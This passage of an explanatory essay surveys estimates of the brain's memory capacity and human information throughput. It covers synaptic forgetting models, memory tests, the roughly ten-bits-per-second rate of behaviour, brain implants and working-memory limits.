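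A better learning rule can increase capacity, but no rule can store more than 2N dense random patterns (patterns in which about half the neurons are on) in a network of N neurons, according to *Robust exponential memory in Hopfield networks* (2014). Patterns in which few neurons are active interfere less, so a network can store many more of them, though each contains less information. According to *The storage capacity of Potts models for semantic memory retrieval*, theorists widely believed, though nobody had proved, that networks of this general type store at most a fraction of a bit per synapse.

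More precise synapses make surprisingly little difference to how many patterns a network can store. *Storage capacity of networks with discrete synapses and sparsely encoded memories* (2021) cites a calculation by the physicist Haim Sompolinsky, who replaced the strength of each connection with one of only two values, depending on whether it was positive or negative. The capacity fell from 0.14 patterns per neuron to 0.10. If brains worked this way, having 26 possible synapse sizes instead of 5 would barely increase their capacity.

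### New memories overwrite old ones

Sompolinsky's network adds up all the patterns at full precision and only then reduces each connection to two values. A brain lacks this advantage because it has to store memories one after another in synapses that have limited strength the whole time.

*Memory capacity of neural network models* (Fusi, 2021) describes how a group led by the physicist Daniel Amit tried to build a memory network on an electronic chip around 1990. New memories overwrote old ones so fast that the network could store almost nothing. The models of the 1980s had avoided this problem by letting connection strengths grow without limit.

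Suppose there are N synapses, each either weak or strong. Every new memory gives each synapse a random instruction to become weak or strong, and the synapse follows it with probability q. Just after a memory arrives, about Nq synapses record it. Each later memory rewrites any given synapse with probability q, so after t later memories the number still recording the first is

Nq(1 − q)^t ≈ Nq e^(−qt)

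To detect the memory, an observer compares all the synapses with the original instructions. Half will match by luck, and the number of lucky matches varies by roughly √N. Dividing the signal by this noise gives the strength of the trace:

√N · q · e^(−qt)

The memory is readable while this is above 1. Setting it equal to 1 and solving for t gives ln(q√N)/q, the number of later memories that can be stored before the original becomes unreadable. *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) gives the same result.

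With a million synapses (√N = 1,000) and q = 0.1, a new memory's signal starts at 100 times the noise and falls to the noise level after ln(100)/0.1, or about 46, more memories. A brain that stored one memory a minute would lose each one within an hour. Adding synapses helps little, because the number of memories grows only with the logarithm of N. Increasing N a hundred million times, to 10^14, would raise that number to about 140.

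Lowering q helps more. The lifetime is longest when q√N equals e, or q = 0.0027 here, which gives a lifetime of √N/e, or about 370 memories. But a new memory then starts at only 2.7 times the noise, so a poor cue may fail to retrieve it even when it is fresh. Slow synapses therefore keep memories longer than fast ones but store them more weakly.

Synapses with more than two strengths face the same trade-off. Fusi reports that if a synapse must pass through m states to get from one limit to the other, the lifetime grows by at most a factor of m² and still grows only logarithmically with N. In *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, Barrett and van Rossum (2008) measured storage in bits, using a model of one neuron that had to distinguish learned patterns from new ones. With two-valued synapses and dense patterns, the neuron stored at most 0.115 bits per synapse. Beyond a certain number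 of synapses, its total storage grew only as the square root of the number of synapses.

### Synapses that learn at several speeds

Fast synapses record new memories strongly and slow synapses keep them longer, so a synapse that can be either might do both. In 2005 Fusi, Drew and Abbott proposed a "cascade" model in which each synapse is either weak or strong but also varies in how easily it changes. A synapse that has just switched strength can easily switch back. If later memories push it further in the same direction, its strength stays the same but it becomes harder to reverse. A new memory therefore leaves a strong trace at first, and part of that trace ends up in synapses that rarely change. The trace fades as 1/t, where t is the memory's age, instead of exponentially.

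Benna and Fusi (2015), in *Computational principles of biological memory*, improved on this with a model they explain using beakers of liquid. The level in the first beaker represents the synapse's strength, so strengthening the synapse adds liquid and weakening it removes liquid. Tubes connect the beakers in a row, with each beaker twice the size of the last and each tube narrower. A recent change shows up in the small first beaker. Liquid from older changes has moved into the large, slow beakers, and it can flow back to restore the first beaker's level after something disturbs it.

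This flow in both directions makes the trace fade as 1/√t. A trace that starts at √N times the noise takes √N memories to fall to the noise level if it fades as 1/t, and N memories if it fades as 1/√t. The table shows lifetimes for a million synapses. The last two rows ignore constant factors, so they are only orders of magnitude.

| Type of synapse | Strength of a new trace (multiples of the noise) | Memories kept |
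|---|---|---|
| Two strengths, q = 0.1 | 100 | 46 |
| Two strengths, q = 0.0027 | 2.7 | 370 |
| Cascade | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Connected beakers | about 1,000 | about 1,000,000 |

Benna and Fusi estimate that, for a human brain with 10^14 synapses, their model improves on earlier ones by a factor of almost 10^7. The model needs few beakers, because each extra one doubles or quadruples the time a synapse can cover. It also fits the finding that people remember better when they space out their practice. Repetitions too close together overfill a beaker, and the excess is lost. If they are too far apart, the liquid has almost settled before the next one arrives.

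The model's performance drops drastically unless strengthening and weakening are closely balanced. Its capacity also assumes an ideal observer who can inspect every synapse, which no neuron can do. Benna and Fusi have nevertheless established that limited synapses need not forget quickly. They suggested testing whether real synapses work this way by strengthening and weakening one at random about 1,000 times and measuring how slowly the effects of earlier changes on its strength fade.

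### What people retain

Another way to estimate storage is to test people. In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), the psychologist Thomas Landauer used experiments on reading and memory for pictures to estimate that people commit about two bits per second to lasting memory. Over a lifetime, allowing for sleep and forgetting, this adds up to about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, which is 400,000 times less than 50 terabytes.

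People can remember a large number of pictures. In *Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details*, Brady, Konkle and colleagues (2008) showed people pictures of 2,500 objects for three seconds each. The participants then saw pairs of pictures and picked the one they had seen before. They were right 92% of the time when the other picture showed a different type of object, 88% when it showed another object of the same type, and 87% when it showed the same object in a different state.

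This is a modest amount of information when measured in bits. Suppose each picture left 20 bits in memory, enough to single it out from a million others. All 2,500 pictures would then come to 50,000 bits, about 6 kilobytes, and people would have taken them in at under 7 bits per second. The tests give only a lower limit on what people remembered, because the experimenters asked only about certain differences, and other questions might have revealed more.

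Knowing a language also takes less storage than one might expect. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) estimates the bits a speaker needs for each part of English, which total about 12.5 million. Nearly all of them are for word meanings, and the estimate for grammar is under a thousand. The figure for meanings is a rough guess because it depends on how finely speakers distinguish one meaning from another. Spread over 18 years, the total is about 1,900 bits a day, and a child could take in that much in about three minutes at ten bits per second.

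### Five gigabytes in fifty terabytes

Zheng and Meister argue that a brain needs very little of its storage capacity. Information can enter it from the genome or through the senses. The genome has about 3 × 10^9 bases at 2 bits each, or 0.8 gigabytes, even if every base helped to build the brain. For the senses, they assume that someone learns day and night for 100 years at ten bits per second, the rate people achieve in a wide range of tasks. That gives 3 × 10^10 bits, just under 4 gigabytes. The total is about 5 gigabytes, a ten-thousandth of the 50 terabytes available.

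The two numbers are not quite comparable, because five gigabytes is the length of a compact description and 50 terabytes measures physical parts. Zheng and Meister point out that the human retina has many millions of neurons but only about 100 types, so a short genetic instruction can specify the same circuit thousands of times. Each copy still needs its own synapses, so a ratio of 10,000 doesn't mean that most synapses are unused.

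The brain's storage capacity is also smaller than 50 terabytes if only retrievable information counts. At Barrett and van Rossum's 0.115 bits per synapse, 10^14 synapses would store about 1.4 terabytes. That is still nearly 300 times what Zheng and Meister say a brain needs, so their conclusion still holds, but by a much smaller margin.

The most important assumption is that people learn no faster than they act. Ten bits per second is the rate at which people use information in a task, but synapses might also change in response to sights and sounds that never affect a task. To fill 50 terabytes in 100 years, a brain would have to store about 130,000 bits every second. That is far more than ten bits per second, but only about a thousandth of the 100 megabits per second that Zheng and Meister give as the most one optic nerve can carry.

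They reply that unconscious learning, where scientists have studied it, takes in very little information. They cite an experiment in which kittens were raised surrounded by vertical stripes, which reorganised some of the wiring in their visual cortex. The kittens saw edges within a range of about 40 degrees, instead of the full 180 degrees found in normal surroundings. Learning this range perfectly would take log₂(180/40), or about two bits. Other average properties of scenes, such as the mix of colours, are similarly simple, and a brain needs to learn them only once because they are the same all over the visual field.

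I find this persuasive for average properties of scenes and less so for everything else. People also learn particular faces, voices and rooms without trying, and we can't infer much about how much of that detail they keep from two bits for the angle of stripes. Still, nobody has shown that they keep anything like 130,000 bits per second, and the totals measured in memory tests are well within Zheng and Meister's limit. Landauer's lifetime estimate is about a thirtieth of their 4 gigabytes. On this evidence, lack of room probably isn't what stops adults from learning more. Slow intake and the overwriting of old memories are more likely limits, and spare synapses would help protect old memories because they let a brain store the same thing many times.

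### Are synapses the store at all?

All the estimates based on synapses assume that memories are stored in the synapses' strengths or wiring. Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate*, collects reasons to doubt this, many of them from the cognitive scientist Samuel Gershman. Most spines in the hippocampus are replaced within about two weeks, but memories can last for decades. Two neurons have to fire within 40 to 60 milliseconds of each other to change a synapse, yet animals can learn to connect events that are hours apart. Fruit fly larvae that have learned to avoid a smell still avoid it as adults, even though metamorphosis dismantles the relevant synapses.

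Some of these objections have good answers, though the fruit fly evidence is harder to answer. Fusi and others have suggested that a memory may begin in the hippocampus and move to more stable synapses in the cortex, so rapid turnover in the hippocampus need not erase it. Large spines can last for months or years. The proteins in a synapse don't last a lifetime, but Francis Crick proposed in 1984 that molecules already switched on could switch on their replacements, so the state would outlast every molecule in it. Cook also counts instincts as evidence, because laboratory mice hide from images of predators that none of their recent ancestors met. But instincts come from the genome, so they aren't evidence of where a brain stores what it learns.

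Cook suggests that neurons may store memories in the nucleus, in the clusters of molecules that copy genes into RNA. The same system keeps a connective-tissue cell the same type for decades, through many divisions. He calls part of this proposal speculation, and acknowledges a difficulty for any theory that memories are stored inside cells. Information would have to travel from the synapses to the store, and then back out as spikes within the second or so it takes to remember something. How either step would happen is unknown.

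If cells do store memories internally, 50 terabytes is an upper bound only on the information stored in synaptic strengths. The estimates from reading, pictures and vocabulary would still hold, because they are based on what people can do and don't depend on where the brain stores the information.

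## How fast people take in and act on information

The estimate that a lifetime's learning fits into a few gigabytes depends on people taking in only about ten bits per second. Zheng and Meister calculated that rate from how much information people handle when they type, memorise cards, play video games or talk.

### Counting possible actions

An observer could in principle calculate the entropy of someone's behaviour by recording many one-second stretches of it and working out how probable each possible stretch was. The result would depend on how finely the observer measured. Tracking a toe scratch in micrometres instead of centimetres distinguishes many more movements and so adds bits, even though the behaviour is the same.

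Setting a task solves this problem, because the task determines which differences matter. The throughput is then

I = H(A) − H(A|C)

where H(A) is the uncertainty about the person's next action, and H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the whole context, including what the task requires at that moment. The remaining uncertainty is noise, such as typing errors. For someone who performs perfectly it is zero, and the throughput equals H(A).

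Take a fast typist who copies a handwritten page at 120 words a minute. At five characters a word, that is ten characters a second. With 26 letters to choose from, each keystroke might seem to carry log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits, which would make 47 bits per second. But English is very predictable, and someone who has read "unfortunat" hardly needs to see the next letter. Shannon estimated in 1951 that a character of English carries only about one bit once we allow for this. So the typist's throughput is

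2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits per second

Meister gave an equivalent account to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site. A typist could produce roughly 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and log₂ 1,000 is about 10, which gives a rate of about 10 bits per second.

Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random letters. If ten bits per second were a strict limit, they could type only about two random letters a second. Most people are much slower than this typist. According to The New York Times (2024), a Finnish team found that 168,000 volunteers typed an average of 51 words a minute. That is only about four bits per second.

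### Memorising a deck of cards

Memory competitions help to rule out the possibility that the speed of people's movements, such as a typist's keystrokes, limits how fast they process information, because competitors take in the information before they have to act on it.

In the event Speed Cards, competitors look through a shuffled deck for as long as they like and later reproduce its order. A deck has 52 × 51 × … × 1 possible orders, or about 2^226, so knowing the order requires about 226 bits of information. The record holder in 2018 looked at the deck for 12.74 seconds and began recall five minutes after it first appeared. Counting only the viewing time, that is about 17.7 bits per second.

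Like S.F.'s 82 digits, this record reflects a trained method. An untrained person who looked for just as long and remembered the first seven cards would have taken in 39 bits, or about three bits per second. Experts are also slower over longer periods. The record for memorising binary digits in five minutes is 1,467, or 4.9 bits per second.

Blindfolded Rubik's cube solving lets us compare the speed of perception with the speed of movement. A scrambled cube can be in any of about 2^65 arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. One record holder inspected the cube for about 5.5 seconds, taking in 11.8 bits per second, then put on a blindfold and solved it, finishing 12.78 seconds after he started. Zheng and Meister point out that such solvers spend about as long looking as turning, so perception seems to be no faster than movement. Dividing the 65 bits by the total time instead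 would give only 5.1 bits per second, so the estimate can change by a factor of two depending on the time used.

### From five bits per second to fifty

Psychologists began measuring these rates soon after Shannon published his theory. In 1952 William Hick asked people to press the key that matched whichever of several lamps lit up. Their reaction times rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of lamps, and *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* explains that this implies a constant rate of information gain, however many choices there are. Going from two lamps to eight adds two bits, which take 0.4 seconds at five bits per second, the typical rate in such experiments.

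In 1954 Paul Fitts measured how fast people process information when they make aimed movements. He defined the difficulty of reaching a target as log₂(2D/W) bits, where D is the distance to the target and W is its width. Practised people reached 10 to 12 bits per second in all four of his tasks. Moving 16 centimetres to a target 2 centimetres wide has a difficulty of four bits, so it should take 0.4 seconds at ten bits per second.

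Zheng and Meister's list puts these results beside many others:

| Activity | Bits per second | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 | 1,467 digits in five minutes |
| Pressing the key that matches a light | about 5 | Reaction times with different numbers of lights |
| Tetris | about 7 | Top players' placements per second |
| Typing English | 10 | 120 words a minute |
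| StarCraft, a strategy video game | 10 | Up to 1,000 actions a minute |
| Aimed movements | 10–12 | Speed and accuracy over about 15 seconds |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 11.8 | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds |
| Listening to English | about 13 | 160 words a minute |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds |
| Reading English | 28–45 | 7 to 9 letters per pause of the eyes |
| Recognising drawings | 30–50 | Usually two drawings in half a second |
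| Speaking, in 17 languages | 39 | Speech rate and information density |

Zheng and Meister's estimate of 7 bits per second for Tetris looks like a mistake. They assume that a piece can land in 36 ways and that the best players place three or four pieces a second. Each placement then carries up to 5.2 bits, which gives about 16 to 21 bits per second. Their estimate is the base-2 logarithm of 36 × 3.5, which would be right for a player who made one choice among 126 options each second.

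The rates for language vary because the calculations discount predictability to different degrees. Listening to English and speaking it should involve similar amounts of information, yet Zheng and Meister list 13 bits per second for listening and 39 for speaking. The lower figure counts one bit per character. The higher one includes much of the redundancy, and they acknowledge that the true rate is lower. Their range for reading also seems high. They base it on the number of letters a reader covers each time the eyes pause, but Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, cite a reading speed of 238 words a minute for non-fiction, which is about 20 bits per second.

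The result for drawings comes from an experiment in which 50 people saw 16 line drawings at once for half a second. Most could name two. If each name is a choice among 1,000 common nouns, two names carry about 20 bits, which gives 40 bits per second. But people may have kept working from a fading impression after the drawings disappeared, and nobody in the study had to sustain that rate.

About ten bits per second is therefore a fair middle value, but the estimates vary by a factor of ten. Many of them describe champions or experts under pressure. Ordinary people sustaining a task for minutes seem to manage between 4 and 20 bits per second. The list also leaves out activities like dancing, where nobody can say which differences in movement count. The evidence for a strict limit is stronger within a single kind of task, because Hick and Fitts both found that the rate stayed the same when they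 made the task harder. The similarity between the figures for typing and card memorising could be partly coincidence.

A factor of four hardly matters for Zheng and Meister's main purpose. If people took in 40 bits per second, the estimate of lifetime learning would rise from 4 gigabytes to 16, still far below 50 terabytes.

### What the eye takes in

Zheng and Meister contrast this slow behaviour with the speed of the senses. The light-detecting cells that people mostly use in daylight are called cones. A cone's voltage varies over about 100 millivolts, with about 1 millivolt of noise, and it can change about 20 times a second. For a channel of this kind, Shannon's theory gives

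capacity = bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal power / noise power)

Power is proportional to the square of the voltage, so the power ratio is 100², or 10,000, and its base-2 logarithm is 13.3. Multiplying by 20 gives about 270 bits per second per cone. One eye has about six million cones, which together could transmit 1.6 gigabits per second.

Dividing roughly a gigabit by ten bits gives a ratio of 10^8, which Zheng and Meister call the sifting number and suggest may be the largest unexplained number in brain science. The ratio is much smaller if we measure the input at the optic nerve, whose million fibres carry at most about 100 megabits per second, assuming 50 spikes per second per fibre and two bits per spike. Xie and Alanwar report an earlier, lower estimate of roughly 10 megabits per second. It was based on recordings from seven types of output cell in the guinea pig retina, which gave 875,000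 bits per second for the whole retina, scaled up to the million output cells of a human retina.

The data rate of a streamed film gives another upper limit on how much information a viewer takes in. High-definition streaming uses about 5 megabits per second, according to The New York Times, and a viewer cannot learn more about the film than the stream contains, even if the cones could transmit more.

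| Where one measures the input | Bits per second | Ratio to 10 bits/s | Ratio to 40 bits/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cones of one eye | 1.6 billion | 160 million | 40 million |
| Optic nerve, strongest stimuli | 100 million | 10 million | 2.5 million |
| Retinal output, scaled from guinea pigs | 10 million | 1 million | 250,000 |
| A streamed film | 5 million | 500,000 | 125,000 |

The famous ratio is at the upper end of a range of about three orders of magnitude. Its numerator is the cones' capacity, which they reach only in bright, high-contrast and rapidly changing light. Ordinary scenes change slowly, and neighbouring cones mostly receive similar light. The retina then compresses the signal at least tenfold before it leaves the eye, so a gap of 100,000-fold or more remains for the brain itself.

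A large gap between input and output is not in itself strange, because recognising something always means discarding most of the input. Zheng and Meister mention AlexNet, an artificial network from 2012 that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories and so reduces an image of 1.2 million bits to 10 bits. The brain can also be doing a lot of work when its output rate is low. Deciding whether a chess position is lost produces at most one bit but can take a very long calculation.

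Zheng and Meister are puzzled that the brain seems to do so little with so many neurons. AlexNet has 650,000 units, and a few square millimetres of cortex contain as many neurons. They see no reason why a brain couldn't run many such networks at once, so their puzzle is largely why people think about one thing at a time.

They also reject the idea that noisy neurons explain the slowness. Averaging out the noise can take many neurons, but a single fibre in the optic nerve can signal an event to within a millisecond, and some single neurons in a monkey's cortex distinguish two stimuli as precisely as the whole monkey does. They estimate that even a cortical neuron firing a few spikes per second transmits about ten bits per second, as much as a person's behaviour. That estimate uses a higher firing rate than the human cortex can probably sustain. At 0.1 to 1 spike per second, a neuron would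 transmit 0.2 to 2 bits per second, so matching a person's behaviour would take 5 to 50 neurons, still a tiny fraction of the brain.

### Seeing more than one can report

Zheng and Meister argue that the common feeling of taking in a rich, detailed scene at a glance, which would require far more than ten bits per second, is an illusion. Vision is sharp only within a few degrees of the centre of gaze, as anyone can check by staring at one letter on a page and counting how many letters on each side are still readable. The scene feels sharp everywhere because people can look at any part of it whenever they want.

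Zheng and Meister respond to claims of photographic memory by calculating the information rates they would require. One well-known artist draws whole cities after a helicopter flight. If he correctly drew 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 possible styles, he would have remembered 10,000 bits from a 45-minute flight, or about four bits per second. His drawings do not get every building right. A 1970 report is harder to explain. It describes a person who saw one half of a random-dot stereogram on one day and the other half on another, and mentally fused the two into a three-dimensional image. With 10,000 dots and two minutes of viewing, this would require nearly 100 bits per second. No supporting study has appeared since, and Zheng and Meister doubt the result partly because the brain combines the signals of the two eyes very early in visual processing.

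These replies show that people retain and report little of what they see, but they are weaker evidence about how much the brain processes before discarding it. Someone typing would still notice a fire in the corner of the room, so the brain must be checking for fires all the time. This checking adds almost nothing to throughput measured in bits. If a fire has a one-in-a-million chance of starting in any given second, learning each second whether one has started provides about 0.00002 bits on average. Throughput therefore leaves out nearly all the work of watching for rare events, which may be substantial.

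Another objection is that unconscious learning shapes the brain without passing through this narrow channel. Zheng and Meister reply that the eye's rapid adjustments, like the changes in kittens raised among stripes, need little information. When the retina adapts to new conditions over a few minutes, the diffuse concentration of one chemical, dopamine, can change how it processes images across the whole visual field.

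### The control of movement

The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski published the most serious objection in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025. As Xie and Alanwar summarise it, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski accept that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thinking but argue that it does not hold for the unconscious control of movement. They say this control uses most of the neurons in the brain and spinal cord and accounts for most of a person's throughput. Sauerbrei had already told The New York Times that the estimate omits the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". But he called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

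It is unclear how much higher the rate would be. Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second, based on 14 groups of joints with 10 possible positions each (3.32 bits), sampled ten times a second. But like counting keys to estimate a typist's rate, this treats every position as equally likely at every moment, when a knee is usually where it was a tenth of a second ago. If each joint group stayed put nine times out of ten and otherwise moved one step in either direction, each sample would carry 0.57 bits instead of 3.32, and the total would drop to about 80 bits per second. Some of those 80 bits would also be noise, since a person can stand in many slightly different ways without falling over.

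However, 14 joint groups and ten positions are a crude description of a body with more than 200 degrees of freedom, and balance corrections may come faster than ten times a second. A proper measurement would treat staying upright as a task and count only the variation that matters for it, but the sources contain no such measurement for a whole body. The estimate of ten bits per second applies to deliberate choices, and moving the body probably takes considerably more.

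Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains how people can move fast while making choices slowly. Someone solving a Rubik's cube makes a few decisions a second, such as which face to turn next. Each turn also involves placing the fingers, adjusting the grip, correcting by touch and using the mechanics of the cube, but these all serve the same decision and add nothing to the measured throughput. Trained movements, the spinal cord, the senses and the object itself handle the details, so a slow series of goals can produce fast, complicated behaviour. Similarly, a short sentence can convey a great deal because the listener already knows the language, the speaker and the situation, and needs only a few bits to work out what is meant.

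Jiang suggests why the stream of goals might be slow. The volumes of mammalian brains differ by a factor of several thousand, but their electrical rhythms have similar frequencies. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki has proposed that muscles set this pace, because the proteins that make muscles contract are much the same in all mammals and commands have to reach the muscles in similar amounts of time. A brain that evolved to control such a body would have had little use for plans that ran thousands of times faster. This is an evolutionary argument, and Jiang acknowledges that the speed of any hidden stream of thought is an empirical question. Similar rhythms also don't determine the number of bits per second, because a brain could in principle choose among more options in each cycle or follow several plans at once.

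### Would a brain implant be faster?

Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink, has described communication with computers as a "bandwidth problem" caused by slow fingers. Zheng and Meister predict that an implant would not solve it, because his brain would still communicate with the computer at about ten bits per second, a rate a telephone could handle.

The prediction assumes that thoughts form no faster than people express them. Zheng and Meister's evidence includes the game of Twenty Questions. If the guesser regularly wins, the other player is choosing from about a million things (2^20), which amounts to 20 bits. The choice takes a few seconds, so the rate is ten bits per second or less, even though no movement slows it. This estimate includes only the thing the player settles on, however, and not any others that came to mind along the way.

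Existing implants are too slow to test the prediction. At one bit per character, an implant that decodes intended handwriting reached 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second, and one that decodes attempted speech reached 62 words a minute, or about five bits per second. Guinness World Records' *Fastest communication speed using a Brain-Computer Interface* lists 78 words a minute, or 6.5 bits per second, for a volunteer in 2022. These speeds matter a great deal to people who can't speak or type, but a fast typist is still faster.

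*SONIC* reports a much higher figure from sheep, over 200 bits per second, which is more than the information rate of human speech. Experimenters played rapid sequences of pure tones to the animals and decoded the tones from a Paradromics implant in the auditory cortex. Because the sheep were not choosing the tones, the experiment measured only how well an implant can read a sensory signal, and Zheng and Meister already agree that those signals are fast.

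Jiang separates three things that people call bandwidth: how much neural activity the device records, how much of it a computer can decode, and how much the user means to express. As devices improve, a computer may detect words that the user is only reading, remembering or deciding not to say. Only words the user selects and accepts count as communication. Jiang therefore expects large gains at first, as implants bypass damaged nerves and predict what someone wants to say, and much smaller gains later. Richer recordings will remain useful because the signal for a single slow decision is spread thinly over noisy activity in many places.

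How much a brain implant could speed up communication depends on what it is compared with. At one bit per character, speaking at 160 words a minute is only a third faster than expert typing. It is three times as fast as the average typist's four bits per second, but a microphone gives the same improvement without surgery. An implant that let a healthy person compose new sentences several times faster than speech, and confirm that they were the intended ones, would show that Zheng and Meister are wrong. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that perhaps no amount of neural engineering could get past the limit, and that nobody really knows why it exists. On this evidence a thousandfold increase seems very unlikely, though a twofold or threefold one would fall within the range of existing estimates.

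Zheng and Meister extend the argument to implants for blind and paralysed people, where the objection about movement has practical consequences. By 2024, they write, everyone who had received an electrode array in the eye was still legally blind. They suggest having a computer describe the scene in words instead, since people extract only about ten bits per second from what they see. That should work well for learning who is in the room, but a sighted person also uses vision to place each foot on an uneven path. A spoken description would be a poor substitute there if walking requires many more bits or needs the information within a fraction of a second. A paralysed person could tell a robot to fetch a drink in a few words, but Jiang argues that controlling an arm continuously, with natural feedback from touch, also gives people back the sense that the movement is theirs.

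### A fly on a tether

Hardly anyone has measured the information throughput of other animals. Zheng and Meister asked researchers who study the fly visual system, which is often studied using information theory, and none had tried to measure the throughput of a whole fly.

Zheng and Meister estimated the rate for fruit flies from a published experiment in which researchers tethered the flies, rotated their visual surroundings horizontally, and recorded how hard they tried to turn. The turning force carried 0.62 bits per second of information about the rotation. H1, a single neuron in a fly's visual system, transmits about 100 times as much information about the same kind of stimulus, so flies seem to show the same gap between fast neurons and slow behaviour.

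The estimate covers only turning, and a fly in free flight also has to control its height, speed and tilt. Even if ten such dimensions each carried as much information as turning did, the total would be only about six bits per second. But a tethered fly can't get anywhere by turning, and Zheng and Meister note that one moving freely may do better. Martin Wiener, a neuroscientist at George Mason University, told The New York Times that researchers should now compare people with other species. Insects that change course in a split second would be good candidates for acting faster than people do.

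## How many things a mind can do at once

People who try to do two demanding things at once mostly alternate between them, although they could in principle divide ten bits per second among several tasks. People who try to keep ten unrelated items in mind forget several. Zheng and Meister find these limits puzzling because the senses process thousands of items in parallel.

### Bits and chunks

The psychologist George Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956) collected early experiments in which people identified one simple quantity at a time. In one, listeners heard a tone and said which of a numbered set it was. They never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but with five or more they made frequent mistakes. The mutual information between tone and answer levelled off at about 2.5 bits, equivalent to telling six tones apart perfectly. With 14 tones, each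 tone carried 3.8 bits, but their answers still conveyed only about 2.5.

The ear's sensitivity does not explain this. Changing the range of frequencies by a factor of 20 hardly altered the result, and people who can identify five high tones in one series and five low tones in another cannot identify all ten when the series are combined. Other quantities gave similar figures, from 1.6 bits for the curvature of a line to 3.9 bits for the position of a pointer. The average was 2.6 bits, or about six or seven categories.

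People can identify more things when those things differ in several features at once. Listeners who judged tones that varied in six features, such as pitch, loudness and duration, transmitted 7.2 bits of information, enough to identify about 150 different tones. That is only 1.2 bits per feature, so they judged each feature less precisely than they would have judged it alone.

Miller expected memory span to work the same way, with a fixed number of bits. People can remember about seven decimal digits, which hold 23 bits, and a word from a list of 1,000 holds about 10, so they should have remembered only two or three words. They remembered about five, or 50 bits, but only about nine binary digits, or 9 bits. Miller concluded that the span is a fixed number of "chunks", or familiar units, almost regardless of how much information each one contains.

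People can remember more by making bigger chunks. Someone who knows a name for each group of three binary digits can turn 101000100111001110 into 504716, which is well within an ordinary memory span. One experimenter, Sidney Smith, drilled himself in such codes until he could repeat about 40 binary digits. S.F. used the same method when he heard digits as running times.

Both limits come out near seven, but Miller suspected that this was only "a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence". Cowan (2001) later argued, in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, that the real limit for memory is three to five chunks. This limit shows up when people cannot group the items, for example because too many appear at once. On this view, the familiar figure of seven digits overstates memory's capacity, because people group the digits and silently repeat them.

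### Slots or a shared resource

If working memory holds about four items, it might have four slots, or it might have a single resource that people divide among the items, leaving too little for each when there are many. Two experiments published in 2008 set out these alternatives. Both theories predict worse performance as items are added, but they predict different kinds of error.

Suppose someone glimpses some coloured squares and then has to pick the colour of one of them from a colour wheel. If memory has four slots, going from four squares to eight leaves half of them out of memory, so the person would guess at random half the time and answer as precisely as before the rest of the time. If memory is a shared resource, the person would remember something about all eight squares and never guess purely at random, but each square would get half as much of the resource. If the variance of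 the errors is inversely proportional to that share, the typical error grows by a factor of √2, or about 1.4.

Weiwei Zhang and Steven Luck ran this colour experiment and found the pattern expected if memory has slots. When the number of squares rose from three to six, precision stayed about the same but guesses became much more common. Paul Bays and Masud Husain asked people to judge whether a remembered item had moved or rotated. Precision fell steadily from one item to six, with no sudden change at four. People also remembered an item more precisely if they were about to look at it, which fits the idea of memory as a resource that they can shift between items.

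Each side can explain much of the other's evidence. If several slots can store copies of the same item, precision will fall as the number of items rises from one to four, even though the slots are fixed. Conversely, some apparent guesses may be accurate memories of the wrong square, which a model that allows only noise and guessing would wrongly count as guesses. In some newer models, the total is not fixed, and people use more resources to remember precisely when the benefit justifies it.

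Reports of the wrong item may also show that working memory is limited in how many links between things, which psychologists call bindings, it can hold. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, gave people lists of words and tested them on one word from each list. People made more errors as the lists grew longer, mostly by choosing another word from the same list and very rarely by choosing a word that had not been on it. Statistical models of the answers confirmed that longer lists damaged memory for which word went where but not memory for the words themselves.

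### The second response has to wait

In other experiments, people do two tasks instead of remembering several things. A person might hear a tone and name its pitch aloud, then see a letter and press the matching key. When the letter comes well after the tone, both responses take their normal time. As the gap shrinks, the response to the letter takes longer and longer. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period.

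A queue explains it well. Suppose each task takes 100 milliseconds to recognise the signal, 200 to choose a response and 100 to make it, or 400 in total. Suppose also that all these steps can overlap between tasks except the choice, which a person can make for only one task at a time. If the letter comes 50 milliseconds after the tone, the tone task occupies the choosing stage from 100 to 300 milliseconds. The person has recognised the letter by 150 but has to wait until 300 to choose a key, and presses it at 600. That is 550 milliseconds after the letter appeared. For any gap shorter than 200 milliseconds,

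response time for the letter = 600 − gap

We can use the same arithmetic to locate the queue. If a faint letter takes 50 milliseconds longer to recognise, the response still comes after 550 milliseconds, because the extra time falls within the wait, but if choosing the key takes 50 milliseconds longer, the response comes after 600. Harold Pashler and others found this pattern in experiments, so many psychologists think the bottleneck is in choosing a response. The delay occurs even when one task involves hearing and speaking and the other involves seeing and moving a hand, so competition for the same senses or muscles cannot fully explain it.

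Musslick and Cohen (2021), in *Rationalizing constraints on the capacity for cognitive control*, review studies in which practising two tasks together shortened the delay and sometimes eliminated it. These results are hard to reconcile with a central stage that can only ever handle one task. Defenders of the bottleneck reply that practice merges the two tasks into one "super-task", but merging would not explain why the improvement can carry over to related tasks that people have not practised.

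Calling the bottleneck a limited resource does not explain it either. Hommel and Dreisbach (2022), in *The editor's challenge*, complain that "no one knows what this resource is". A theorist can always say that two tasks interfere because they share a resource, and then cite the interference as evidence that the resource exists.

### Why more neurons might not help

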